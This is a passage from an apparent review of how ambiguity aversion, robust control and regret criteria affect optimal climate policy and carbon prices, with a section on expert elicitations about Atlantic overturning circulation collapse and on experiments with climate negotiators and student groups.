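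The standard damage function gives losses of 1.7% of output at 2.5°C of warming and 6.5% at 5°C. Millner and colleagues also tried a function by the economist Martin Weitzman, which gives the same loss at 2.5°C but 9% at 4°C and 25% at 5°C. With Weitzman's function, the benefit of the 560 path exceeds 20% of consumption in every case they plot, and ambiguity aversion increases it substantially.

They explain the contrast with a formula for the discount rate on consumption under ambiguity:

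ρ = δ + ημ − ½η²(σ² + σ₀²) − ½ξ|1 − η²|σ₀²

Here δ is the discount rate on utility, η is relative risk aversion and μ is average growth. The variance of growth within a model is σ², and the variance of average growth across models is σ₀². Only the last term contains ξ, and that term equals 15σ₀² when η is 2 and ξ is 10. If the models' average growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the term lowers the discount rate by a negligible 0.0015 percentage points. A standard deviation of one percentage point lowers it by 0.15 percentage points, which matters a good deal over a century.

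With standard damages, the variance across models was less than a millionth of the mean growth rate. A higher climate sensitivity hardly changed how rich people became in the models. With Weitzman's damages, the spread relative to mean growth was 10 to 100 times larger in the 22nd century.

In the formula, ambiguity aversion also has no effect when η is exactly 1. This results from the choice of functions rather than from the climate. As η approaches 1, the utility function adds an ever larger constant to every outcome, so the differences between models become tiny relative to the total.

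The damage function changed the paper's conclusion. The first version of *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2010) only doubled the standard damages, and concluded that the value of abatement was more sensitive to risk aversion than to ambiguity aversion. After adding Weitzman's function, Millner and colleagues described ambiguity aversion as plausibly a major driver of the case for abatement. The data cannot settle which function is right. Millner and colleagues point out that economists usually estimate damages at about 2.5°C and extrapolate to higher temperatures using a formula supported by essentially no data.

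### When later planners can respond

In Jensen and Traeger's model, the planner adjusts policy while learning about climate sensitivity, instead of following an emissions path that stays fixed even if the climate turns out to be very sensitive. The planner starts with a best guess of 3°C for climate sensitivity and a variance of 3, and updates the estimate each year after observing the temperature. Raising the coefficient of ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 adds less than $4 per tonne to the social cost of carbon in 2015 (the harm done by one more tonne of emissions).

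Ambiguity aversion adds less to the value of acting now when later planners can respond to bad news, because their response narrows the gap between the models' losses and reduces the extra benefit of acting now under the worse model. Suppose climate change reduces utility by 2 units under an optimistic model and 10 under a pessimistic one, with equal weights. An exponential φ with a coefficient of 0.1 then puts a weight of 0.69 on the pessimistic model. If a measure removes 1% of the loss in either model, the ambiguity-averse planner values it 25% more than the neutral planner does. Now suppose later planners can halve the loss under the pessimistic model by tightening policy after bad news. The losses are then 2 and 5, the weight on the pessimistic model falls to 0.57, and the extra value the ambiguity-averse planner places on the same kind of measure falls to 6%.

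Jensen and Traeger confirmed this by examining states of the world far from the optimal path. With large carbon stocks, the difference in the social cost of carbon between ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-neutral planners reached 33%. It reached almost 150% when climate sensitivity was also very uncertain.

Jensen and Traeger conclude that policymakers can rely on the best-guess probabilities, and doubt that today's planners should tax carbon more heavily just because they expect their successors to ignore bad news. That conclusion is sound if policy is near-optimal, but the off-path figures are the relevant ones for a world that has already emitted far too much. They also leave out fat-tailed distributions, which give extreme warming more weight, and irreversible tipping, which limits what later planners can do. Lemoine and Traeger added tipping partly to see whether it would make the premium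 much larger, and it did not.

### Ambiguity about costs can lower abatement

All the simulations so far make warming or tipping ambiguous. Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang use a model with smooth ambiguity preferences in which the cost of abatement is also ambiguous, and ambiguity about this cost has the opposite effect. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (KeAi, 2025), the publisher's summary of their article, gives the figures.

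| What is ambiguous | Optimal cut in emissions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.49% | |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.93% | +5.4 points |
| Economic damage from warming | 54.11% | +2.6 points |
| Cost of abatement | 48.79% | −2.7 points |

Ambiguity aversion can push abatement up or down, depending on what is ambiguous, because an averse planner gives more weight to the models with the lowest expected utility. If climate sensitivity or damage is ambiguous, expected utility is lowest under the model in which each tonne of carbon dioxide does the most harm. Abatement is worth most under that model, so aversion favours cutting more. If the cost of abatement is ambiguous, expected utility is lowest under the model in which cutting emissions is most expensive, so aversion favours cutting less.

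The same mechanism appears in a simple formula. Suppose the planner cuts a share *a* of emissions and suffers a total loss of

½D(1 − a)² + ½Ca²

where D measures damage and C the cost of abatement. The best cut is D / (C + D), or 50% if both are 2. Now suppose D may be 1 or 3 with equal weight, while C is known to be 2. A neutral planner still cuts 50%. A planner who puts a weight of 0.69 on the worse model acts as if D were 2.38, and cuts 54%. If C may be 1 or 3 instead and D is known, the same planner acts as if C were 2.38, and cuts 46%. If both are ambiguous and independent, the two effects cancel in this symmetrical example and the cut goes back to 50%.

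Abatement protects the planner from ambiguous damage, since cutting all emissions would prevent it whatever the value of D. But it also exposes the planner to ambiguous costs, which doing nothing would avoid whatever the value of C. Millner and colleagues derive a general condition for abatement that follows the same logic as the lemma of Alary and colleagues: an ambiguity-averse planner moves towards the policy that narrows the spread of expected utilities.

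Liu and colleagues find that ambiguity about damage can reinforce ambiguity about sensitivity but offset ambiguity about costs. They also find that optimal abatement can fall sharply, even to zero, when the decision-maker believes that others have overstated climate change or its damage. This last result concerns beliefs more than attitudes toward ambiguity, since an ambiguity-neutral planner with the same beliefs would also abate less.

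Which effect is larger in practice depends on where the ambiguity is greatest. Millner and colleagues suggest that economists know more about the costs of abatement than about its benefits. If so, ambiguity aversion probably still raises abatement overall. Liu's figures are consistent with that, since the increases for sensitivity and damage add up to more than the decrease for costs. But they also show that ambiguity about climate policy is not enough by itself to imply that an ambiguity-averse planner must cut emissions more.

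### Distrust of damages and of new technology

*Optimal Climate Policy When Damages Are Unknown* (Rudik 2020) applies robust control to climate-economy models in which the planner can learn about damages and can also suspect that the damage function is wrong. Learning raises expected welfare by $750 billion, judged by the planner's own beliefs in advance. This figure is the value of information, not a premium for ambiguity aversion.

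Rudik concludes that robust control may improve welfare in hindsight if the planner's damage function leaves out possible catastrophes. The working-paper version, *Optimal Climate Policy When Damages are Unknown* (2016), adds that the gains may take decades or centuries to arrive. If the planner's model is correct, the extra caution only lowers welfare, as in the pollution model.

Barnett and colleagues model a planner who may doubt how emissions affect temperature, how temperature affects output, when research will produce a clean replacement for fossil fuels, and how productive ordinary investment will be. They solve the model with each doubt separately and then with all four at once. Doubt about the clean technology has by far the largest influence.

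The adversary distorts the rates of sudden events by the same kind of exponential factor as the tipping hazard, and makes the discovery of clean energy less likely. If a discovery would raise welfare by θ, the adversary cuts its rate to 37% of the best guess, so a breakthrough that the planner expected in 50 years on average would take 136.

Barnett and colleagues' planner responds by cutting emissions straight away, partly to limit damage and partly to give research more time to succeed. Research spending also rises over the range of distrust that they consider most relevant. Liu's result also concerns the cost of doing without fossil fuels, but there a pessimistic planner cuts less because cutting emissions today may be expensive. In Barnett and colleagues' model, the worry is that a cheap replacement may arrive late, so a pessimistic planner expects emissions to go on for longer and starts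 cutting sooner.

Barnett and colleagues say their numbers illustrate mechanisms, because such a simplified model is hard to calibrate. The ranking of the four doubts is therefore more informative than any carbon price from the model, but even the ranking depends on treating clean technology as a single breakthrough.

### The cost of not knowing where the threshold is

*The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* (Titton, 2026) reports the largest premium for tipping points. Crossing the threshold may lock the world into a hotter regime, and the planner cannot easily assign probabilities to that event. Titton finds that this uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon by 12% to 50% compared with scenarios where the planner has complete information. For tipping points below 2.5°C of warming, the increase is $20 to $40 per tonne of carbon equivalent.

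This premium measures the loss from ignorance, which even an ambiguity-neutral planner bears. Suppose a threshold is at either 2°C or 4°C, with equal probability. Stopping just short of 2°C gives a benefit of 6, stopping just short of 4°C gives 10, and crossing the threshold causes a loss of 20. A planner who knew the threshold would get 6 or 10, or 8 on average. A neutral planner who does not know it can stop early for a safe 6, or continue and expect 10 − ½ × 20 = 0. This planner therefore stops early and gets 2 less on average than the informed one. Titton's premium applies to the carbon price and not to welfare, but it also comes from comparing planners who differ in what they know. Lemoine and Traeger's 6% to 12% comes from comparing planners who know the same things but differ in how much they dislike ambiguity. Titton's figures therefore do not show that Lemoine and Traeger underestimated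 the effect of ambiguity aversion.

Titton also finds that early discovery of the tipping point reduces the premium by 9%. If the reduction is proportional, a premium of 50% would fall only to about 45.5%. Warming responds slowly to emissions cuts, so a planner who discovers a nearby threshold may have little time to avoid it. Titton concludes that abatement in the coming decades is crucial and early discovery might offer only moderate relief.

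How economists model the physics of tipping can change the best policy even without ambiguity. Titton (2024), in *The Dangers of Abatement Procrastination in a Tipping Climate*, modelled ice that reflects less sunlight as it melts. If the loss of reflectivity is large enough, the climate has two stable temperatures at the same concentration of carbon dioxide, such as about 4°C and 7.5°C above pre-industrial levels at 610 parts per million. Once the ice has melted, removing the last tonne emitted does not bring it back. The best policy in this model cuts emissions faster than in the more common models, which treat tipping as a random jump that becomes more likely with warming. The random-jump version behaved much like a climate with no tipping point. An economist who uses random jumps may therefore start from too low a carbon price, before adding any premium for ambiguity.

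### Regret across 100 models

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) avoid putting weights on models. They combine five scenarios for population and growth, two climate models, two versions of abatement costs and five damage functions into 100 model structures. For each structure, they find the emissions policy that maximises expected welfare, then test each policy in all 100 structures.

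A policy's regret in a given structure is the welfare it loses compared with the best policy for that structure. The most robust policy has the smallest maximum regret. It reaches full decarbonization by 2050 and limits peak warming to 2.2°C on average, with a range of 1.8°C to 2.6°C. Across all combinations of policies and structures, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C. A policy that maximizes average welfare, with equal weights on the 100 structures, decarbonizes nearly 30 years later.

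The robust policy is strict because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high. The worst cases combine high emissions with damages that permanently slow economic growth.

Minimising the largest regret does not by itself lead to caution. Suppose doing nothing gives welfare of 100 in a mild climate and 50 in a harsh one, while strong abatement gives 60 and 55. A maxmin planner chooses strong abatement because its worst outcome is 55 rather than 50. A regret-averse planner does nothing, because the largest regret from doing nothing is 5, compared with 40 from strong abatement. Regret depends on how each policy compares with the best alternative in the same climate, and a smooth ambiguity planner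 does not make that comparison. The 2050 date therefore has no direct equivalent among the smooth ambiguity results.

It is also unclear how much of the 30-year gap comes from aversion to regret. Rennels and colleagues tried a milder rule that minimises average regret, and it also led to full decarbonization by 2050, with an almost identical path until then. They infer that the result does not depend on the exact form of regret. However, average regret is the average welfare of the best policies minus that of the chosen policy. The best policies are the same whatever the planner chooses, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare with equal weights. A neutral planner restricted to the 100 candidates would therefore also decarbonize by 2050, following almost the same path until then as a planner who minimises worst-case regret. The later date comes from a separate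 optimisation that could choose a path outside the list of candidates.

Rennels and colleagues hold each policy fixed even as evidence accumulates and leave most climate tipping points to future work. Jensen and Traeger's results suggest that letting later planners respond would reduce the regret from acting too slowly, whereas irreversible tipping would probably increase it.

### Why the estimates differ

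Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni's study differs from the others in the table because its data are experts' estimates of a catastrophe, the collapse of an ocean current. According to Jensen and Traeger, the catastrophe in this study has a fixed size and happens either at a known date or never.

| Study | What is uncertain | Comparison or criterion | Tipping point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millner and colleagues | Climate sensitivity | Smooth ambiguity, fixed policies | No | Benefit of the 560 path rises from 0.63% to 0.76% of consumption, and much more with steep damages |
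| Jensen and Traeger | Climate sensitivity | Smooth ambiguity, policy responds | No | Carbon price up by less than $4 per tonne |
| Lemoine and Traeger | Temperature threshold | Extra aversion to uncertainty about tipping | Yes | Carbon tax up by 6% in 2015 and 7% to 12% in 2050 |
| Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni | Probability of a catastrophe | Smooth ambiguity | Catastrophe at a fixed date | Theory alone does not fix the direction |
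| Liu and colleagues | Sensitivity, damage or abatement cost | Smooth ambiguity | No | Emissions cut of 51.5% becomes 56.9%, 54.1% or 48.8% |
| Rudik | Damage function | Robust control and learning | Possible catastrophes missing from the model | Robust control may pay off in hindsight |
| Barnett and colleagues | Warming, damage, technology, investment | Robust control | Sudden news about damages, but no physical tipping | Earlier emissions cuts and more research |
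| Titton | Temperature threshold | Ignorance against complete information | Yes | Carbon price up by 12% to 50% |
| Rennels and colleagues | Structure of the whole model | Smallest maximum regret | Mostly no | Full decarbonization by 2050 |

Results from smooth ambiguity models vary partly because economists assume different strengths of aversion. Lemoine and Traeger's coefficient of 100 corresponds to a ξ of 98 on the scale used by Millner and colleagues, who consider a ξ of about 10 representative. If the effect grew in proportion to the coefficient, a planner with a ξ of 10 would raise Lemoine and Traeger's tax by only about 1%.

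Jensen and Traeger attribute the larger premiums in robust-control studies to extreme attitudes, since they regard robust control as close to infinite ambiguity aversion. This is fair for studies that consider only the worst model. But when distorting the weights on models incurs an entropy penalty, a finite penalty parameter θ corresponds to a finite degree of smooth ambiguity aversion, as Berger and Marinacci showed. The premium then depends on how low the economist sets θ.

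The size of the potential loss matters at least as much. Ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-neutral planners agree closely when the most pessimistic model predicts a loss of a few percent of output in a distant century when people are much richer. They diverge when the predicted loss is a quarter of output, or when nobody will respond to the bad news.

The percentages also apply to different carbon prices. Lemoine and Traeger's 6% applies to a near-term tax of $10 to $14 per tonne. If a $40 premium in Titton's paper is at most 50%, the price with complete information is at least $80. A planner's discount rate and damage function can change the carbon price by more than most of the ambiguity premiums in the table.

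### What the simulations leave open

Climate-economy models have never been tested on predicting a century of warming and growth. Heal and Millner (2015) stress that economic models of long-run growth and technological change have less of a track record than climate models, although policy depends heavily on both. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, quotes Geoffrey Heal's view that such models help economists understand how complex systems behave but are too inaccurate for quantitative conclusions. Cai replies that governments still have to set a carbon tax rate and need models to do so.

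The difficulty is greater for ambiguity. Economists can calculate how a given planner should respond to a given set of models, but they cannot use that calculation to identify a catastrophe that none of the models contains or to determine how averse to ambiguity a planner should be. They usually estimate ambiguity aversion from choices between lotteries or from asset prices, then apply the estimates to everyone's welfare over centuries.

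The simulations also do not determine how much weight each model should get. Millner and colleagues weighted their 20 distributions equally because they could not tell which studies were better, and they say that climate experts would no doubt choose different weights. They consider the weights part of a decision-maker's beliefs and think they should come from rigorous elicitation.

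## Expert disagreement about the collapse of an ocean current

Interviews with climate scientists about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) have produced the kind of estimates that the smooth ambiguity model needs. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni (2017), in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, treat each scientist as a candidate model. They find that ambiguity aversion raises abatement, mainly because the scientists disagree much more about a hot world than a mild one. The increase is modest. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on whether experts still agree about the mild world.

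### Twelve scientists and one question

The AMOC carries warm surface water north through the Atlantic and returns cold water south at depth. The oceanographer Henry Stommel proposed in 1961 that such a circulation can have two stable states. As Carbon Brief explains, enough fresh water could push the AMOC into a weaker state, and restoring the original conditions would not bring it back. A collapse would cool the lands around the North Atlantic by several degrees and could raise sea level there by up to a metre.

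For *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues (2007) interviewed 12 leading climate scientists between July and September 2004. The interviews generally lasted five to seven hours and followed a 60-page protocol. Among other things, the researchers asked for the probability that a collapse "will occur or will be irreversibly triggered" by 2100, given different amounts of warming since 2000. They defined a collapse as a loss of more than 90% of the circulation's present strength.

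Three experts considered a collapse impossible and one did not answer. The other eight gave probabilities above zero, which spread out as warming increased.

| Warming between 2000 and 2100 | Answers from the 11 experts who responded |
|---|---|
| 2°C | Four at 5% or more |
| 4°C | Three at 40% or more |
| 6°C | Six at 10% or more, including four at 50% or more and two at 90% |

Climate models of the time suggested a lower risk of collapse. When researchers quadrupled carbon dioxide in 11 models, the current collapsed in none of them within 140 years. The experts thought that the models represented small-scale mixing poorly, and the simulations left out ice loss from Greenland. A good reason to interview scientists is that they can correct for flaws like these.

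### How the abatement model measures disagreement

Berger and colleagues use the two-period set-up from Berger's work on prevention, with abatement *a* as the effort. Future consumption is *w*, or *w* − L after a collapse, and expert *m* puts the probability of a collapse at p(a, m). Expected utility according to that expert is

U(a, m) = u(w) − p(a, m) · [u(w) − u(w − L)]

The planner combines these values with the smooth ambiguity formula. To summarise how far the experts disagree, Berger and colleagues use the variance of their probabilities:

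σ²(a) = Σ μ(m) · [p(a, m) − p̄(a)]²

where μ(m) is the weight on each expert and p̄(a) is the weighted average. The variance falls with abatement if, on the whole, the pessimists expect abatement to reduce the probability by more than the optimists do.

Whether ambiguity aversion raises abatement depends on ambiguity prudence (how absolute ambiguity aversion changes with expected utility) and on whether abatement narrows the experts' disagreement. Berger and colleagues combine these two factors in a proposition to compare the abatement of ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-neutral planners.

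| As abatement rises, disagreement | Decreasing absolute aversion | Constant | Increasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows | More | More | Either |
| Stays the same | More | The same | Less |
| Widens | Either | Less | Less |

Wider disagreement among experts does not always justify larger emissions cuts, although FEEM, the institute where all three economists worked, announced the paper with the message that "the more experts disagree the more we should reduce emissions". If disagreement is equally wide at every level of abatement, its width does not affect how much a planner with constant absolute aversion abates.

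The variance is also a less reliable guide than the proposition implies, because it gives the right answer for two experts but can fail for three. Suppose the experts' estimates are 0%, 20% and 30%, and a measure lowers only the middle one, to 17%. The variance falls, and a neutral planner values the measure at one percentage point of probability. The smooth planner from the earlier examples, with φ(U) = −exp(−10U) and utility of 1 or 0, has constant absolute aversion and should value the measure more, but values it at only about 0.7 points because the measure achieves nothing if the most pessimistic expert is right. The stricter condition of Alary and colleagues, which compares every pair of experts, excludes such cases.

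### Narrowing disagreement matters more than prudence

To apply the model, Berger and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each expert's answers and weighted the experts equally. Based on the average size of past economic disasters, they assumed a collapse would cost 20% of GDP, a figure they call speculative.

The variance of the fitted curves rises with warming, so abatement narrows the disagreement. Berger and colleagues then calculated the known probability that the planner would consider as bad as the experts' conflicting estimates. With logarithmic utility, their planner has constant absolute ambiguity aversion, so prudence has no effect. Greater ambiguity aversion still made this equivalent probability rise faster with warming, which makes avoiding each degree of warming more valuable. Because they calculated this probability directly, their result for the 2004 data does not depend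 on the variance rule.

To isolate the effect of prudence, they invented experts whose curves run parallel, so that abatement leaves the disagreement unchanged. The effects had the predicted signs but were visible only when ambiguity aversion was very strong. The invented estimates have a standard deviation of only about 6 percentage points, compared with roughly 35 for the real answers at 6°C. Prudence matters less when experts disagree less, so this test may understate its effect.

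### Abatement with and without ambiguity aversion

Berger and colleagues also added the experts' curves to DICE. In their version, the world learns in 2100 whether the circulation has collapsed, and a collapse permanently removes a further 20% of GDP. They measure extra abatement as the percentage cut in cumulative emissions from 2010 to 2100, compared with a version of DICE without a catastrophe.

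One coefficient measures the planner's aversion to risk, and another measures the planner's aversion to uncertainty across experts. The planner is ambiguity neutral when the two coefficients are equal, rather than when the second is zero.

| Risk aversion | Aversion to uncertainty across experts | Attitude to ambiguity | Extra abatement | Carbon price in 2015, per tonne of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
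| No catastrophe in the model | | | 0% | $17.70 |
| 1 | 1 | Neutral | 15.3% | $20.80 |
| 1 | 10 | Averse | 18.8% | $21.50 |
| 4 | 4 | Neutral | 23% | $22 to $23 |
| 4 | 10 | Averse | 26.6% | $23.20 |
| 10 | 10 | Neutral | 42.4% | $27.00 |

Ambiguity aversion adds about 3.5 percentage points of abatement in both comparisons. With risk aversion at 1, it raises the carbon price by 3% and lowers warming in 2100 from 2.89°C to 2.84°C. Risk aversion has a much larger effect, and so does the possibility of a collapse, even on a neutral planner. Most of the extra abatement in the table would occur without any ambiguity aversion, although Berger and colleagues describe the increase from model uncertainty as significant.

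The rows with risk aversion at 4 are the better evidence about the two drivers. A planner with this level of risk aversion has absolute ambiguity aversion that increases with expected utility, which on its own would reduce abatement. Abatement still rises, so the effect of narrowing disagreement must outweigh the effect of the planner's lack of prudence.

The effect grows with the size of the loss. With risk aversion at 4, raising the other coefficient from 0 to 10 increases abatement by 1.3% if a collapse costs 10% of GDP, 8.1% if it costs 20% and 19.8% if it costs 30%. These figures overstate the effect of ambiguity aversion, because a planner with coefficients of 4 and 0 likes ambiguity. In the 20% case, a little under half of the increase comes from making that planner neutral to ambiguity.

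Experts could also agree on the probability of a collapse but disagree about the damage. Berger and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion then raises abatement, unless absolute ambiguity aversion increases with expected utility. The same mechanism explains Liu and colleagues' result for ambiguous damage.

### When the low-emission world is the disputed one

The sign of the effect could change if the experts' answers followed a different pattern. Suppose two experts have equal weight, and switching from high to low emissions cuts the average probability of a collapse from 30% to 10%. The neutral planner values the switch at 20 percentage points in every row below. The smooth planner is the same as in the three-expert example.

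| Estimates with high emissions | Estimates with low emissions | Neutral | Smooth | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 45% | 5% and 15% | 20 | 27.4 | 30 |
| 18% and 42% | 0% and 20% | 20 | 21.6 | 22 |
| 20% and 40% | 0% and 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 25% and 35% | 0% and 20% | 20 | 16.9 | 15 |

In the first row, which resembles the 2004 answers, ambiguity aversion makes the switch worth 37% more. The premium shrinks as the experts' disagreement about low emissions approaches their disagreement about high emissions. In the last row, the pessimist expects less from cutting emissions than the optimist does, and ambiguity aversion makes the switch worth 16% less.

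The 2004 answers fit the first row partly because experts who all think mild warming is unlikely to cause a collapse cannot disagree much about its probability. If their average is 2%, the standard deviation cannot exceed 14 percentage points, whereas an average of 30% allows up to 46. Berger and colleagues also forced every fitted curve to start at zero for a world with no warming after 2000, which excludes the possibility that the circulation was already bound to collapse.

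Thorsson (2026) reports in *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests* that Philip Holden and colleagues simulated whether the AMOC would collapse even if warming stopped now. They estimated the probability at 10% to 23%, depending on how much meltwater is flowing off Greenland.

Suppose two experts hold these two views but agree about everything else. If the circulation is not already doomed, both think it has a 30% chance of collapsing with high emissions and a 5% chance with low emissions. Their total estimates of the chance of collapse are then 37% and 46% with high emissions, and about 15% and 27% with low emissions. Cutting emissions widens the gap between their estimates from 9 points to 12, because the pessimist thinks the circulation is more likely to be doomed already. The smooth planner values the cut about 4% less than the neutral planner does.

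### Are a dozen experts a dozen models?

Treating each expert as a separate model is convenient, but experts read the same papers and use the same data. The 12 experts' median estimates of the circulation's present strength ranged from 14 to 18 million cubic metres a second, while climate models ranged from 10 to 30. Zickfeld and colleagues attribute this agreement to the experts' confidence in the same recent observations. Experts may therefore agree closely because they rely on a shared source, which could be wrong.

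Shared sources also affect the weights. The average probability of a collapse at 6°C is 27%, using the lowest figures consistent with the experts' answers. If the three experts who ruled out a collapse had all relied on the same argument, a planner might count them as one model, and the average would rise to 33%. That would change the policy of a neutral planner too, but it would not change the policy of a maxmin planner who considered every expert credible.

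Berger and colleagues use equal weights because they have no information about the experts' relative qualifications. They cite Zickfeld and colleagues' warning that "the route to scientific truth is not a matter of voting" and that an outlier may be right. The warning is a good reason not to discard outliers, but it does not justify giving everyone the same weight. Zickfeld and colleagues chose experts to represent the range of mainstream opinion, and replaced two who declined with others of similar background. They did not try to make the number of experts holding a view reflect how likely that view was to be true, so under equal weights the planner's beliefs depend partly on the choice of experts.

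The weights on the experts affect the size of Berger and colleagues' result more than its direction. Disagreement grows with warming in any mix of curves that start together at zero and then spread apart. Giving more weight to the three experts who ruled out a collapse would reduce abatement, but disagreement would still grow with warming.

A single curve may also misrepresent what an expert believes. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* raises this question about elicitations in general. A scientist who is unsure whether the probability is 5% or 40% still has to name one number, so the data don't record that ambiguity. Zickfeld and colleagues found signs that some answers were unreliable. Two experts gave a fairly high probability that a collapse would occur or become inevitable by 2100, but a low probability that it would occur by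 then. Both answers can be true if the collapse takes time, but one of the experts could not readily reconstruct his reasoning when asked to explain.

Zickfeld and colleagues also warn that experts tend to be overconfident, and they tried to counter this by asking for extreme values before best estimates. No choice of weights can help if all the experts are wrong in the same way. Berger calls this problem misspecification, and the smooth model does not address it.

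The interview question asked how the probability of collapse depends on the amount of warming by 2100, but it may have left out an important factor, the speed of warming. Researchers at Utrecht University now argue that speed matters too and that there may be no fixed temperature threshold, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean* (2026). If so, two experts could disagree about a given temperature only because they imagined reaching it at different speeds.

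### What newer evidence does to the spread

Since 2004, scientists have become more worried about a collapse but no closer to agreeing on its probability. In June 2026, 61 experts from 11 countries met to discuss the question. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the world warms, but disagreed about whether it can or will tip under realistic emissions. They also agreed that statistical early warning signals are not yet reliable enough to detect an approaching tipping point.

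Published estimates vary widely:

- *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) puts the chance of a collapse before 2050 at 59%, plus or minus 17 points.
- René van Westen, co-author of a 2025 study, put the risk of reaching a tipping point by 2100 at over 90% with high emissions and over 50% with intermediate emissions, in The Maritime Executive's *Collapse of Key Atlantic Ocean Current May Begin as Early as 2060*.
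- *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) calls the probability "poorly constrained". It cites an experiment in which two of ten runs of a climate model collapsed. That suggests a probability of 20%, but with so few runs a 95% confidence interval extends from about 3% to 56%, even if the model is perfect.

These figures cover different dates, emissions and definitions of collapse, so they cannot simply replace the 2004 curves.

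Projections of how much the circulation will weaken still disagree, even when their ranges are narrower. climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) describes a study by Portmann and colleagues that gave more weight to climate models that match observations. The study projects that the circulation will weaken by 51%, plus or minus 8 points, by 2100 under intermediate emissions. The unweighted models gave 32%, plus or minus 37 points. Another study, from 2025, projected a decline of only 18% to 43% across all scenarios. Some news reports mistook the 51% for a probability of collapse.

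Portmann and colleagues' projections of weakening have a wider range with low emissions, at 19.5% plus or minus 25.4 points. This is the opposite of the pattern behind Berger and colleagues' result, although even the upper end of the range is far from a collapse.

Another study described by climatetippingpoints.info addresses collapse more directly. It followed climate models beyond 2100 and extrapolated their trends to estimate that the circulation would eventually shut down in about 25% of models under low emissions, 37% under intermediate emissions and 70% under high emissions. These figures are shares of models, not real-world probabilities, and they include gradual shutdowns without a tipping point.

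Berger and colleagues' measure can be applied to these shares by treating each climate model as an expert who is certain of the outcome. The standard deviation is then 46 percentage points with high emissions, 48 with intermediate emissions and 43 with low emissions. Disagreement therefore widens slightly between high and intermediate emissions and narrows only with low emissions. The strong convergence in the 2004 answers has almost disappeared, because the current now shuts down in a quarter of the models even with low emissions.

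Stefan Rahmstorf, who was interviewed in 2004 and co-authored the elicitation, now puts the likelihood of a shutdown at "more than 50%". He and Richard Wood, another interviewee, co-wrote the 22-author review *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Dijkstra, van Westen and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that the circulation already has more than one stable state under present conditions. A planner who repeated the interviews today would have to decide whether to still treat the views of these two co-authors as separate models.

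Research may eventually narrow the spread, but the experts' forecasts suggest that this will take time. In 2004, 10 of the 12 gave at least a 60% chance that a 15-year research programme costing $500 million a year would reduce their uncertainty about the circulation's strength in 2100. In 2026, the most contentious question at the workshop was whether the circulation had already weakened since about 1850.

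## How people respond to unknown probabilities, and whether planners should be ambiguity averse

Most people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones when they bet on urns, and so do climate negotiators. Group experiments with thresholds resemble real tipping points more closely, but free-riding affects the results too strongly for them to show what a single planner should do. Theorists also disagree about whether a planner should be ambiguity averse at all. If so, someone still has to choose the degree of aversion, and data give little help when the event has never happened.

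### Climate negotiators and four urns

For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) interviewed 80 people from 49 countries at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. Forty-three were negotiators, including three heads of delegation, and most of the others represented NGOs or worked in research.

Each participant compared an urn known to hold 50 red and 50 black balls with three other urns in turn. They named a colour to bet on, then chose one of the two urns or said they were indifferent. A correct bet paid €50, but only about one participant in 50 played for real money.

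| Alternative to the known urn | Preferred the known urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 balls in an unknown mix | 46 | 22 | 12 |
| One expert says all balls are red, another says all are black | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| A coin toss decides whether all balls are red or all are black | 24 | 41 | 15 |

Of the 80 policymakers, 46 were ambiguity averse in Ellsberg's sense, as were 70% of the 189 students who made the same choices in a laboratory at Bocconi University. The urn with two experts is most like the Atlantic circulation problem, where each scientist was treated as a candidate model. About half of the policymakers avoided that urn, so the usual assumption that planners are ambiguity averse describes many of them but far from all.

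These choices show the direction of a preference but not its strength. Someone who would give up one cent to bet on the known urn counts the same as someone who would give up €10, so the results cannot determine how curved φ should be. Berger and Bosetti also acknowledge that relatively little evidence links choices between urns to decisions outside the laboratory.

### Groups that must avoid a threshold together

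Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, studied 180 students in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account ended below a threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money.

Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values, from €0 to €240 in steps of €20. For the ambiguous version, a student in another room distributed 52 balls among the 13 values however they liked, without knowing why. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the resulting probabilities.

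| Threshold | Average group contribution | Lowest and highest | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | €121 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 |
| Risky | €101 | €58 and €122 | 2 of 10 |
| Ambiguous | €83 | €26 and €118 | 0 of 10 |

The drop from €101 to €83 is weak evidence that ambiguity makes people less careful. Each version had just ten groups, and their contributions varied widely, so the drop is only about 1.6 standard errors. It is also statistically insignificant in a regression that controls for each group's opening proposals and first-round contributions.

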